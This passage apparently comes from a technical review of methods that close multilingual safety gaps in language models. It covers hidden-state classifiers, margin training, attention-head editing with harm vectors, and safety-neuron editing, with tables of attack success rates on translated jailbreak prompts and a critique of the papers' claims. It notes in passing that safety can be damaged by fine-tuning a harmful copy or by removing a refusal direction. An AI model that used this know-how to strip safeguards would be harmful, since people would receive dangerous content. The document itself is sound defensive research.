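| Qwen, ordinary training | 8.9 | 10.7 | 7.0 |
| Qwen, with LASA | 3.2 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

LASA cut the remaining ASR by a third to two thirds, whichever method it built on. This is better evidence for the approach than the comparison with MPO, because the runs in each pair differ only in whether they use the classifier.

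Some of the gain may come simply from putting a good harm detector in front of a chat model. Two further runs would have helped test this. One would give the verdict to the original model, with no extra training, to see whether the last stage is needed. A model that already follows instructions might refuse after reading in the inserted text that it should. The other would take the verdict from a separate guard model, to see whether the classifier has to sit inside the language model.

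### Implied harm and false alarms

LASA works less well when a prompt only hints at something harmful. Yang and colleagues tested it on prompts that swap words for emojis. ASR fell from 29% to 3% when the emojis replaced the original words almost one for one, but only from 33% to 11% when the reader had to work out the meaning. ORPO did better on these indirect prompts, at 4%, while plain KTO did worse, at 15%.

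One indirect prompt used emojis to ask how to buy illegal drugs online and have them delivered. The model misread the emojis as a scenario about risk assessment and began interpreting them one by one. The classifier uses only the information the model has computed by the middle layer, so its verdict comes too early if the model needs the later layers, or several sentences of reasoning, to identify what a prompt is about.

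The classifier can also mistake harmless prompts for harmful ones. LASA turns each false alarm into an instruction to refuse, so a model could start refusing harmless questions that it used to answer. Yang and colleagues did not test for over-refusal. They used only prompts that are clearly harmful or clearly harmless, and they acknowledge that this leaves out requests whose danger depends on how the model answers. A classifier with two outputs can't represent such requests.

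The classifier's training is easier to broaden than the model's. Yang and colleagues point out that the classifier never writes text, so developers can train it on a large and varied set of prompts without damaging the model's writing. For example, developers could add harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, in many languages.

### Widening the distance between harmful and harmless prompts

LASA assumes that a model already represents harm in Swahili well enough for a classifier to detect it. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* (ICML 2026) instead starts from the diagnosis that, in low-resource languages, the hidden states of harmful prompts lie too close to those of harmless ones.

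Its analysis measures how far a prompt's hidden state lies from the region occupied by harmless prompts, a distance called the spatial margin. Harmful English prompts lie well outside that region, but their translations into low-resource languages lie much nearer to it. The spatial margin gap is the difference between the margin in English and the margin in another language. A larger gap correlates strongly with a higher attack success rate across languages.

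The training method, Multilingual Spatial Margin Gap-based Optimization (SMO), uses this gap as the training signal for each prompt. Suppose a harmful English prompt lies 5 units from the harmless region, its Arabic translation 4 units and its Swahili translation 2. The gap is 1 for Arabic and 3 for Swahili, so the Swahili version has further to move. SMO is also meant to leave the model's performance in English unchanged.

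SMO is similar to MPO, but it uses a distance between prompts instead of a preference between answers. Both methods use English as the standard and compute a separate target for each example. Because SMO's margin depends only on prompts, measuring it doesn't require translated refusals, and poor translations of answers can't distort it. SMO also trains directly on the separation between harmful and harmless prompts, unlike the consistency loss of Bu and colleagues.

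On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, SMO cut attack success rates in low-resource languages to near zero, often exactly zero, while general multilingual performance stayed strong. If this holds up, it is the best result of any method so far, particularly on Qwen, where MPO and LASA both left many successful attacks in Swahili. But a zero for Qwen in Swahili would mean less if the judge counted unusable text as safe.

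The diagnosis needs the same caution as MPO's reward gap, because a model's poor Swahili could produce both a small margin and a high attack success rate without one causing the other.

Training on the margin with SMO lowered ASR, which is stronger evidence than the correlation. But hidden states also change when training targets something else. Zhao and colleagues plotted Llama's hidden states before and after MPO, and their arrangement had changed in Chinese, Arabic and Swahili, even though MPO's loss uses only the probabilities of answers in those languages. A wider margin may therefore be partly a by-product of learning to refuse.

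### Is the signal weak or unused?

LASA and SMO seem to explain the safety failures in Swahili differently. LASA treats them as a failure to use information the model already has, and uses a classifier to extract that information. SMO changes the hidden states instead, because it treats the information as too weak.

Both can be right. In the example above, the harmful Swahili prompt lies 2 units from the harmless region instead of 5, but is still outside it. A classifier can catch the prompt by drawing a boundary at 1 unit. The model learned to refuse mostly from English and might refuse only at a distance of 4 or more, in which case it would still answer the prompt.

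Independent measurements fit this account fairly well. *Minionese* reports that the separation shrinks in languages with less training text and is much smaller in Swahili than in comparable languages, which supports SMO's diagnosis. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* supports LASA's diagnosis, because harm remained detectable in most of the 23 languages it covers. It also found that harm scores shift downward in low-resource languages, so a threshold that suits English can miss harmful Swahili prompts. LASA's classifier learns its threshold from English, Chinese and Korean, so this shift may explain some of its remaining failures in Swahili. A few labelled Swahili prompts might be enough to correct the threshold.

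LASA needs no data in the target language, so a developer can apply it to hundreds of languages at once, though it will work badly in some. SMO compares each English prompt with its translation, so it needs translations for every language it is meant to protect. But SMO's result is part of the weights and needs no extra software when the model runs.

Neither method can teach a model a language it doesn't understand. In such a language, LASA's classifier would be close to guessing. SMO could still widen the margin on its training prompts, but perhaps only by making the model sensitive to words common in harmful requests. The model would then miss harmful requests that avoid those words and refuse harmless ones that contain them. Running a LASA classifier on both kinds of prompts, before and after SMO training, would show whether SMO adds information about harm or only amplifies what the model's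 middle layers already contain.

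## How can a model's attention heads be edited for each language?

MPO, MLC, LASA and SMO all train the model that people will use. In *Soteria*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025) instead train a separate copy of the model to give harmful answers, then subtract a multiple of the resulting weight change from the original model. They subtract it only from attention heads that help the model work in a given language.

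### Harm vectors

The harm vector is the difference between the weights of the harmful copy and those of the original model:

$$H = \theta_{\text{harm}} - \theta$$

Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the original and 0.53 in the harmful copy. Its entry in the harm vector is 0.03, and subtracting that from the original weight gives 0.47. Developers hope this edit makes the model safer, since the opposite change made it more harmful. They start from a harmful copy because, as *LSSF* (2026) notes, it takes much less training to damage a model's safety than to build it.

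*Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (2024) used this arithmetic to repair models that had become less safe after being fine-tuned for a task. Its method, Resta, adds a safety vector to the fine-tuned model. *SafeMERGE* (2025) reimplemented Resta by reversing the sign of the harmful copy's changes and scaling them by a factor between 0.1 and 0.5. An optional step called DARE first drops some of the fine-tuning changes and scales up the rest. *LSSF* keeps only a low-rank part of the safety vector, or a few main directions of change.

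Subtracting the whole harm vector can raise ASR. In *Safety Arithmetic*, Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024) tried it on Llama-2 and Mistral with five English tests, and ASR rose in nine of the ten cases, by up to three percentage points. When they subtracted only the vector's largest entries, a trimming step taken from the model-merging method TIES, ASR fell in all ten. On AdvBench, for example, Mistral's ASR fell from 61% to 40% with the trimmed vector but rose to 63% with the whole one.

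Besides editing weights, the full Safety Arithmetic method shifts the hidden states towards safe answers at inference time, which brought Mistral's ASR down to 24%. Hazra and colleagues call the method training-free, although it requires training the harmful copy first.

### Scoring the heads

Soteria also subtracts only part of the harm vector, but it picks that part by attention head instead of by size. In Llama-3.1-8B, each head produces 128 numbers, $h_i$, for each token. The head's own block of output weights, $W_i^O$, turns these into 4,096 numbers, which the model adds to the hidden state:

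$$a_i = h_i W_i^O$$

Banerjee and colleagues score every head separately in each language, using five simple tasks: giving a word's opposite, naming a country's capital, naming its currency, sorting news by topic, and telling positive film reviews from negative ones. For Hindi, they translate the tasks into Hindi and proceed as follows:

1. They give the model prompts with several solved examples and one open question, such as "awake: asleep, future: past, up: down, tall: short, vanish:". They record each head's output and average it over all prompts for the task, which gives $\bar{a}_i$.
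2. They shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt reads "awake: down, future: past, up: asleep" and so on. The model can no longer tell what the task is and becomes less likely to answer correctly.
3. They run the shuffled prompt again, but replace one head's output with its average from the correct prompts.
4. They measure how much this raises the probability of the right answer.

In symbols, the effect of head $i$ on a shuffled prompt $\hat{p}$ with the right answer $r$ is

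$$\text{effect}_i(\hat{p}) = P(r \mid \hat{p},\, a_i := \bar{a}_i) - P(r \mid \hat{p})$$

If the model gives "appear" a probability of 10% after the shuffled prompt and 16% with the head's output restored, the head's effect is 0.06. The head's score in Hindi is its average effect over all five tasks and their shuffled prompts.

None of these prompts is about safety. The score measures how much a head helps with opposites and capitals in a given language, although the abstract describes the chosen heads as those most responsible for harmful content. Methods for editing safety neurons find them by comparing harmful and harmless prompts. Banerjee and colleagues justify their choice by citing *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024) for a correlation between how much heads matter for tasks and how much they matter for safety. That study looks for safety heads directly,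 by measuring how much each head contributes to refusing harmful requests.

A head that helps with opposites in every language will score highly in all of them, so a high score in Hindi doesn't make a head specific to Hindi. But *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (2026) reports that some heads serve mainly English, some mainly Hindi and some both. *Focusing on Language* (2025) takes the top 2% of heads for each language and excludes those that matter in general. Soteria keeps the top half for each language without excluding the generally important ones, so the average head is selected for six of the twelve languages that Banerjee and colleagues tested.

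### The edit

For each head on a language's list, Soteria subtracts the matching part of the harm vector from the head's output weights:

$$W_i^O \leftarrow W_i^O - \lambda H_i$$

Here $H_i$ is the part of the harm vector that belongs to $W_i^O$. All other weights are unchanged. Banerjee and colleagues found values of $\lambda$ between 1 and 2 work well.

Soteria edits 512 of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads. Each has an output block of 128 × 4,096 weights, so the edited share of the model is

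$$\frac{512 \times 128 \times 4096}{8{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 3.4\%$$

which the paper rounds to 3%. The figure is small because output weights are a small part of the model, even though the edit reaches half of all its heads.

The subtraction takes a single calculation, but Soteria still requires training. A developer first has to fine-tune a copy of the model on harmful questions with harmful answers, and then keep that copy from leaking. The scoring also requires translated tasks and many runs of the model for every language.

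The edits for Bengali and Tamil affect different heads, so they produce two different models. An operator would have to detect each user's language and load the matching version, but a prompt that mixes languages has no obvious match.

### One set of heads for all languages

Banerjee and colleagues also tested a variant, SoteriaU, that needs only one edited model. It keeps the heads that rank near the top in at least nine of the twelve languages (75%). The table gives ASR on MultiJail before and after this edit in seven of the languages. The team used Google Translate for the languages that MultiJail lacks, including Tamil and Telugu.

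| ASR (%) | English | Chinese | Hindi | Arabic | Bengali | Tamil | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43 → 26 | 51 → 20 | 54 → 22 | 32 → 23 | 34 → 32 | 52 → 22 | 30 → 16 |
| Qwen2-7B | 35 → 25 | 23 → 10 | 37 → 20 | 8 → 8 | 14 → 11 | 47 → 34 | 30 → 28 |
| Mistral-7B | 35 → 12 | 37 → 8 | 27 → 18 | 32 → 28 | 20 → 2 | 10 → 4 | 5 → 2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 21 → 4 | 22 → 4 | 35 → 20 | 21 → 18 | 16 → 15 | 26 → 22 | 23 → 21 |

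ASR fell in 47 of the 48 model-language combinations and stayed the same in the other. The size of the drop varied widely. On Llama, the same edit cut ASR from 52% to 22% in Tamil but only from 34% to 32% in Bengali, and Banerjee and colleagues don't explain why.

An edit can lower ASR and still widen the multilingual safety gap. Phi's ASR started at 21% in English and 26% in Tamil, a gap of five points. The edit worked so much better in English that the gap grew to 18 points.

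Llama's 43% in English is also surprisingly high, since Zhao and colleagues measured 15% for the same model on the same prompts. Much of the difference probably comes from how the answers were judged. Banerjee and colleagues had GPT-4o decide whether a text meets ethical standards or contains anything that raises ethical concerns, and an answer can raise concerns without helping anyone do harm. They left out answers that GPT-4o couldn't judge because its content filter blocked them, and these may include some of the worst ones.

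### Results on XThreatBench

Banerjee and colleagues built a second test, XThreatBench, from Meta's content rules. It has 3,000 prompts in ten categories, including hate speech, malware and financial scams. An earlier version of their paper gives 25 prompts per category, which works out to 250 per language.

A model without safeguards wrote the prompts in English. GPT-4o removed the harmless ones, and the Perspective API, which scores how toxic a text sounds, removed those below 0.7. The toxicity filter probably favours crude wording over polite requests for dangerous help. Google Translate translated the prompts into the other eleven languages, and native speakers checked 100 prompts each in Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu. One of the sample prompts printed in the paper has the Tamil text of another sample, which may be only a slip in the figure.

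The paper contrasts XThreatBench with earlier tests that translate English prompts, but XThreatBench also consists of translated English prompts. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) points out that the harms in such tests come from their English source.

SoteriaU did worse on XThreatBench than on MultiJail. ASR fell in 37 of 48 cases, stayed the same in six and rose in five. All five rises were on Phi, in Arabic, Thai, Bulgarian, Bengali and Telugu. The largest was in Thai, where ASR rose from 5% to 16%. That is about 28 more harmful answers out of 250, too many to attribute to chance. Banerjee and colleagues still write that SoteriaU consistently beats the unedited models.

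### Where the text and the tables disagree

Banerjee and colleagues describe low-resource languages as the hardest case for Soteria. In their tables, the highest attack success rate (ASR) on MultiJail before the edit in Bengali, Tamil or Telugu is 52%, and Llama's average over the three falls from 39% to 23%. Their text gives higher figures for low-resource languages, with ASR often exceeding 60% before the edit and rarely dropping below 40% after it.

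The text also gives rates of around 35–45% for Mistral and Phi after the edit, but in the tables neither model exceeds 26% in low-resource languages even before the edit. The paper's bar charts agree with the tables, since their scales for these models and languages end at 30%. The text is probably wrong, and the final rates are lower than it suggests. The text is correct that Soteria helps less in low-resource languages. Qwen's average fell by about half in high-resource languages, from 24% to 11%, but only from 30% to 24% in low-resource ones.

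Another mismatch makes Soteria look better than it should. Banerjee and colleagues add Korean and Japanese in an appendix and report that the gains closely mirror those in the main languages. On XThreatBench, the four models' rates in these two languages fall from 41–52% to 8–16%. No model starts above 30% in the twelve main languages, so the drops in the appendix are about as large as the highest starting rate in those languages, or larger. The two sets of results can hardly come from the same prompts and the same judging standard.

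### Comparison with earlier weight arithmetic

Banerjee and colleagues compared Soteria with Resta, Safety Arithmetic and TIES on Llama and Qwen. These are the approximate ranges they give for high-resource languages on MultiJail:

| ASR (%) | Unedited | TIES | Resta | Safety Arithmetic | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30–40 | 30–35 | 30–35 | 25–30 | 15–20 |
| Qwen2-7B | 28–30 | 20–25 | 20–25 | 20–25 | 15–20 |

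They report the same order in other languages and on XThreatBench. The ranges are rough, since their tables list 42% and 24% for the unedited models.

TIES is the most informative comparison because it changes about as many weights as Soteria. In this test, it subtracts the largest 3% of the harm vector's entries, wherever they are in the model. Soteria still did much better on Llama, which suggests that the output weights of attention heads are a good place for the edit. A difference in scale could also explain part of the result, because Banerjee and colleagues report a range of $\lambda$ for their own method but no settings for the others. Resta was also at a disadvantage because it is meant for models that fine-tuning has made less safe, and these models hadn't been fine-tuned.

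Soteria also offers some protection against deliberate attacks. When Banerjee and colleagues removed Llama's refusal direction, the attack success rate on MultiJail in low-resource languages was 61% without Soteria and 36% with it. The edit must therefore do more than strengthen that direction, and it may make the model less inclined to write harmful answers in the first place.

### What does the edit cost the model?

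Soteria hardly changed the models' scores on MMLU or on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

| Before → after | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.0 → 72.9 | 44.14 → 44.14 |
| Qwen2-7B | 70.3 → 70.3 | 54.2 → 54.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.84 → 61.79 | 59.37 → 59.34 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 69.0 → 69.0 | 64.0 → 64.0 |

Both tests are in English, so they are weak evidence about the effects of editing heads that the model uses for Tamil. In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026), switching off randomly chosen heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on mathematics problems from 73% to 67% in English, but from 48% to 14% in Swahili. Soteria adjusts the weights of heads, which should do less damage than switching them off, but nobody has measured its damage in languages other than English.

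Banerjee and colleagues report no test of over-refusal either, nor how often the edited models' answers make sense or are in the right language. Their judge checks only for ethical problems, so it would probably pass an answer in garbled Telugu. This may be why Mistral's starting ASR is 35% in English but only 5% in Telugu.

### Does it matter which heads one edits?

To test the scoring, Banerjee and colleagues applied the edit to randomly chosen heads. These are the average results on MultiJail:

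| ASR (%) | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, unedited | 42 | 44 | 39 |
| Llama, random heads | 32 | 29 | 34 |
| Llama, selected heads | 19 | 24 | 23 |
| Qwen, unedited | 24 | 22 | 30 |
| Qwen, random heads | 21 | 20 | 29 |
| Qwen, selected heads | 11 | 11 | 24 |

Editing the selected heads worked better than editing random ones in every comparison, although random heads achieved three quarters of the improvement on Llama in medium-resource languages. If the random runs also edited half of all heads, they would have included about half of the selected heads by chance, which would make the scoring look less useful than it is.

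But the selected heads in this table probably aren't language-specific. Their figures match the averages for SoteriaU to within a point in all three groups of languages and on both tests. The comparison therefore seems to show that heads important in most languages are better targets than random ones.

An experiment that varied the share of heads edited casts more doubt on the need to select them. With half of the heads edited, ASR was 20% in high-resource languages, 23% in medium-resource ones and 28% in low-resource ones. With all of them edited, it was 17%, 19% and 29%, and MMLU was at most 0.3 points lower. On these figures, editing every head works about as well, and it requires no scoring, no translated tasks and no separate model for each language. Selecting heads would be worthwhile only if it better preserved abilities in languages other than English, which the experiment didn't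 test.

The table directly compares heads chosen for each language with heads shared by all languages, using published XSafety rates averaged over twelve languages.

| Average ASR (%) | Unedited | Heads chosen per language | Shared heads (SoteriaU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.8 | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| Qwen2-7B | 5.3 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.9 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 7.0 | 3.9 | 4.5 |

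Choosing heads for each language improved results by about one more point on three models and made them slightly worse on Qwen. The difference was larger for Bengali on Llama, at 8% with heads chosen for Bengali and 12% with shared heads, although the text gives 8% for both. A gain of about one point would hardly justify keeping twelve versions of a model for most uses.

Soteria assumes that harmful tendencies lie partly in the heads that handle a given language and can be subtracted there. The subtraction lowers ASR in most cases. There is much less evidence that the effect is specific to the language whose heads are edited, because Banerjee and colleagues never edited the heads for one language and measured safety in another. If the assumption holds, editing the Bengali heads should improve safety much more in Bengali than in Tamil. *Focusing on Language* ran this kind of cross-check for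 general ability, by switching off each language's heads and measuring how much worse the model became at predicting text in every other language.

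## Can safety be transferred by changing only a few neurons?

Soteria edits half of a model's attention heads. Two methods published in February 2026 change smaller units called safety neurons. These are single neurons whose activity differs between harmful and harmless prompts and which affect whether the model refuses. Sparse Weight Editing calculates a change to these neurons' weights without gradient training. The other method fine-tunes only these neurons on translated refusals and freezes the rest of the model.

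### Finding safety neurons in the feed-forward blocks

Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, start from two sets of English questions, one harmful and one made up of ordinary reasoning problems. They machine-translate both into seven other languages, run everything through the model and record each feed-forward neuron's average activity on either set. A neuron counts as a safety neuron in a language if it passes one of two tests:

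- Its activity rises much more on harmful questions than is usual in its layer. The rise must be more than two standard deviations above the layer's average.
- The rise is large compared with how much the neuron's activity varies from question to question. This ratio, known as Cohen's d, must exceed 1.

Suppose a neuron's activity averages 1.4 on harmful questions and 0.6 on harmless ones, a rise of 0.8. If the rises in its layer average zero with a standard deviation of 0.3, this neuron's rise is 2.7 standard deviations above the average, so it passes the first test. If its activity varies by about 1.0 between questions, Cohen's d is 0.8, so it fails the second. The neuron still counts under the formula in the paper's appendix, although the main text describes neurons that pass both tests.

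The first test will pick out some neurons in almost any layer, whatever those neurons do. If the rises followed a normal distribution, it would select about 2.3% of the neurons in each layer. Liang and colleagues don't report how many neurons they ended up with.

Liang and colleagues first tried amplifying the English safety neurons while the model ran. This made answers safer in several languages, but by very different amounts. They then measured how much the safety neurons of different languages overlap, dividing the number two languages share by the number found in at least one of them. The overlap was considerable for high-resource languages and much smaller for low-resource ones. Amplifying the English neurons does little for a language that hardly uses them, so they decided to change how the neurons respond to that language instead.

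### What the edit tries to achieve

The edit should make the safety neurons respond to a harmful question in Bengali, for example, as they already do to its English original, without changing their response to harmless questions.

Let each row of $X_{\text{low}}$ be the layer's input for one harmful question in a weaker language, and each row of $X_{\text{safe}}$ its input for one harmless question. $W$ holds the safety neurons' current weights, one column per neuron, and $Y$ holds their activity on the English originals. The change in activity that the edit should produce is

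$$D = Y - X_{\text{low}} W$$

and the edit $\Delta$ minimises

$$\| X_{\text{low}} \Delta - D \|^2 + \gamma \| X_{\text{safe}} \Delta \|^2 + \lambda \| \Delta \|^2$$

where the squared norm of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries. The first term is small when harmful questions get the wanted change. The second is small when harmless questions get no change, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. The third, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the edit itself small, which matters because a few example questions can't pin down thousands of weights.

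This method matches the English activity only approximately, because the calculation leaves out a nonlinear function that also affects a neuron's activity in these models.

Like the consistency loss of Bu and colleagues, the edit needs translated questions but no translated answers.

### A worked example

Consider one safety neuron with only two inputs. A harmful Bengali question has the input $(1, 1)$, a harmless one has $(1, 0)$, and the neuron's activity on the harmful question should rise by 2. With $\gamma = 10$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the edit $(a, b)$ has to minimise

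$$(a + b - 2)^2 + 10a^2 + 0.1(a^2 + b^2)$$

The solution is $a = 0.018$ and $b = 1.802$. The harmful question's activity rises by 1.82, close to the target of 2, while the harmless question's rises by only 0.018. The edit mostly changes the second input's weight because both questions share the first input, so changing that weight would also affect the harmless question.

Without the harmless term ($\gamma = 0$), the edit would be $(0.95, 0.95)$. The harmful question would rise by 1.90, slightly more than before, but the harmless one would rise by 0.95.

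The protection covers only harmless questions that resemble the examples. Suppose a question about how to kill a computer process has the input $(1, 0.9)$ because it sounds like a harmful one. The first edit raises the activity for this question by 1.64, nearly as much as for a real threat. The harmless examples were reasoning problems, which probably include few questions that sound harmful.

### Solving it in one calculation

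The objective is a sum of squares, so its minimum has an exact formula. Define

$$Q = \lambda I + \gamma X_{\text{safe}}^\top X_{\text{safe}} + X_{\text{low}}^\top X_{\text{low}}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The best edit is then

$$M = Q^{-1} X_{\text{low}}^\top D$$

In the worked example, $Q$ has the rows $(11.1, 1)$ and $(1, 1.1)$, $X_{\text{low}}^\top D$ is $(2, 2)$, and the formula gives $(0.018, 1.802)$. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, $Q$ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, which a modern computer can invert in seconds.

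Liang and colleagues add a limit of $r$ on the edit's rank, so it can combine at most $r$ independent patterns of change. For 200 safety neurons with 4,096 inputs each, an unrestricted edit has 819,200 free parameters, while an edit of rank 32 has about 136,000. Fewer free parameters make it harder for the edit to fit quirks of the example questions.

Like the consistency loss, this step uses singular values. The closest rank-$r$ matrix to a given one keeps its $r$ largest singular values and sets the rest to zero. Truncating $M$ directly in this way would treat all errors in the weights equally, although errors that disturb harmless questions raise the objective more. The method therefore finds a matrix $R$ with $Q = R^\top R$, truncates $RM$ instead, and multiplies the result by $R^{-1}$. Multiplying by $R$ stretches each direction according to how much an error there would raise the objective.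 The final matrix is the exact optimum at rank $r$.

The formula covers one layer, and Liang and colleagues leave edits that span several layers to future work.

### Results on 313 prompts per language

For testing, they translated StrongREJECT, an English set of 313 harmful prompts, into the same seven languages. A guard model judged the answers. The comparison includes MPO, the reward-gap method, and MPO combined with the edit. The table counts unsafe answers from Qwen2.5-7B.

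| Unsafe answers out of 313 | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | Japanese | Thai | Indonesian | Bengali | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 16 | 12 | 21 | 39 | 27 | 21 | 98 | 48 |
| Edit | 3 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 6 | 60 | 24 |
| MPO | 6 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 7 | 25 | 17 |
| MPO + edit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 11 | 11 |

The edit does about as well as MPO in six of the languages, even though it takes only a single calculation. It does much worse than MPO in Bengali, where the model's safety most needed improvement.

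The next table gives each model's average over all eight languages. These averages are calculated from the paper's counts for each language, because the MPO averages in its appendix cover only six.

| Average ASR (%) | Before | Edit | MPO | MPO + edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 28.3 | 17.5 | 19.5 | 13.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.7 | 6.5 | 9.3 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 60.9 | 47.7 | 30.4 | 19.0 |
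| Qwen2-1.5B | 21.4 | 9.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.6 | 13.0 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 25.7 | 8.9 | 7.5 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.3 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 1.2 |

The edit beat MPO on both Llama models and lost to it on all five Qwen models. Combining the two gave the lowest average rate of unsafe answers on every model, so the edit usually prevents some unsafe answers that MPO misses. The exception is Qwen2.5-1.5B, where adding the edit to MPO removed only three more unsafe answers out of 2,504.

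Liang and colleagues' edit removed between 16% and 41% of unsafe answers in Bengali, depending on the model, compared with 39% to 94% in Chinese. They describe the gains as especially pronounced in low-resource languages and on small models, but their Bengali counts don't support this. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, unsafe answers fell in both Bengali and English, but the gap between the two languages grew from 122 unsafe answers to 135.

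Unsafe answers in Hebrew rose slightly on both Llama models after the edit, from 109 to 115 on the smaller one and from 39 to 46 on the larger. These changes could be chance, but the edit clearly didn't help. On the smaller model, MPO alone raised the count to 135, and adding the edit only brought it back to the original 109.

The test, which Liang and colleagues call "zero-shot", used new prompts, but every test language was also in the data used to compute the edit. The results therefore don't show whether the edit would improve safety in a language absent from that data.

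### Does the edit copy English behaviour?

The edit reduced unsafe answers in English from 16 to 3 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 61 to 14 for Qwen2.5-3B. English should hardly have changed if the edit only made the neurons respond to Bengali as they do to English, so the edit must have a more general effect. It may raise the neurons' activity on dangerous-sounding text in any language, much as the first experiment did by amplifying them.

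The results for Qwen2-0.5B are a second reason for doubt. The model gave unsafe answers to 224 of the 313 English prompts, more than in any other language, so its English activity was a poor example of safe behaviour. The edit still lowered the number of unsafe English answers to 176 and the average ASR by about a fifth.

The paper does not test for over-refusal, which a general push towards refusal could cause. Its judge would also probably rate garbled Bengali as safe.

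Most models lost little on the standard tests. Qwen2.5-7B went from 32.0% to 31.6% on MGSM, the mathematics test, and from 49.4% to 49.2% on a multilingual version of MMLU. The largest losses were about two and a half points: Qwen2-0.5B fell from 7.8% to 5.3% on MGSM, and Qwen2.5-1.5B from 27.5% to 25.1%. Llama-3.2-1B's MMLU score barely changed, but it started at 26.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so it had little room to fall.

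### How much does each part of the edit matter?

All the ablations used Llama-3.2-1B. The rank hardly mattered, as ASR stayed between 14.9% and 17.5% across eight ranks from 4 to 512, with no trend. The default rank of 32, used for all the main results, gave the worst result. A rank of 4 gave 15.4%, so a few patterns of change are enough.

The choice of neurons may not matter much either. Liang and colleagues replaced their original selection with one from *NeuroStrike*, an attack method that trains a simple classifier to detect harmful prompts and picks the neurons it relies on most. ASR was 14.9% with these neurons and 17.5% with the original selection. Going from rank 32 to rank 64 makes just as large a difference, so this isn't good evidence that the classifier picks better neurons. There is no run with random neurons, so we can't tell how much of the gain depends on editing safety neurons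 in particular.

The last ablation removes one of two ingredients that the paper calls "UtilityAnchor" and "Regular".

| | ASR (%) | MGSM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| Both ingredients | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| Regular only | 17.3 | 11.0 |
| UtilityAnchor only | 68.6 | 0.1 |

UtilityAnchor appears to be the set of harmless questions. Liang and colleagues never define Regular, but it may stand for regularisation, the term that keeps the edit small. That would explain why the model broke down without it, since the edit could then change the weights enormously to fit a few examples. Without the harmless questions, the model was just as safe but lost 40% of its mathematics score. According to the text, using Regular alone gives weaker safety gains, but its ASR in the table is slightly lower.

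On this reading, the harmless questions protect the model's abilities while barely reducing its safety, as in the worked example.

### Neurons that other languages share with English

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, look for safety neurons in the attention weights rather than in the feed-forward blocks. Each attention layer has four weight matrices. The first three compute a query, a key and a value for every token. The layer compares a token's query with the keys to determine how much of each value that token receives. The fourth matrix contains the output weights, which Soteria edits. Zhang and colleagues define a neuron as a row of one of the first three matrices or a column of the fourth.

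They measure a neuron's importance by how far the model's output vector moves when they switch the neuron off:

$$\Delta(x, N) = \| f(x) - f_N(x) \|$$

where $f(x)$ is the output for text $x$ and $f_N(x)$ is the output without neuron $N$. They then select the neurons as follows:

1. They average this over 802 harmful prompts with refusals and keep the top 3% of neurons in each layer.
2. They do the same with 1,000 ordinary questions and answers.
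3. They remove the second list from the first. The neurons that remain are the language's safety neurons.
4. They compare each language's safety neurons with the English ones. Those on both lists are the shared safety neurons.

Disabling the selected neurons made the models much less safe, while disabling random ones had little effect.

Languages that share more neurons with English tended to have a lower ASR, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that a shortage of shared neurons limits safety in weaker languages. But, as with MPO's reward gap, a model's poor knowledge of a language such as Nepali could explain both the shortage of shared neurons and the higher ASR.

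### Training only the English safety neurons

Shared neurons are by definition part of the English set, so the method trains all the English safety neurons and tries to make other languages use more of them. The training data are the 802 English prompts and refusals together with their translations. The loss is that of ordinary SFT, but a mask $m$, which is 1 for the chosen weights and 0 for all others, limits each update:

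$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \left( m \odot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} \right)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, so a weight whose mask entry is 0 never changes. After training, other languages shared more safety neurons with English than before.

Zhang and colleagues trained only 0.51% to 0.57% of each model's weights, but even that seems to be more than their own definition allows. Attention weights make up about a sixth of Llama-3.1-8B, so the top 3% of attention neurons comes to 0.50% of the model. According to the paper, 95% of the English list also appears on the list for ordinary questions. If the two lists are equally long, removing the overlap should leave about 0.03% of the model, roughly a twentieth of what they trained. They may have trained the whole top 3%, including neurons that matter just as much for harmless text.

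The method saves some memory, but no translation. It needs a prompt and a refusal in every training language, like the standard methods.

### Does it matter which neurons one trains?

The table gives the average ASR on MultiJail in seven languages: English, Chinese, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Afrikaans and Nepali. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a common fine-tuning method that saves compute and memory by freezing the original weights and training a small low-rank addition to them.

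| ASR on MultiJail (%) | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.93 | 19.86 | 31.47 |
| English safety neurons | 1.59 | 8.75 | 2.22 |
| Random neurons | 5.12 | 19.46 | 13.06 |
| English data only | 23.49 | 21.72 | 10.98 |
| LoRA | 33.06 | 19.55 | 33.06 |
| Full fine-tuning | 8.84 | 9.25 | 3.76 |

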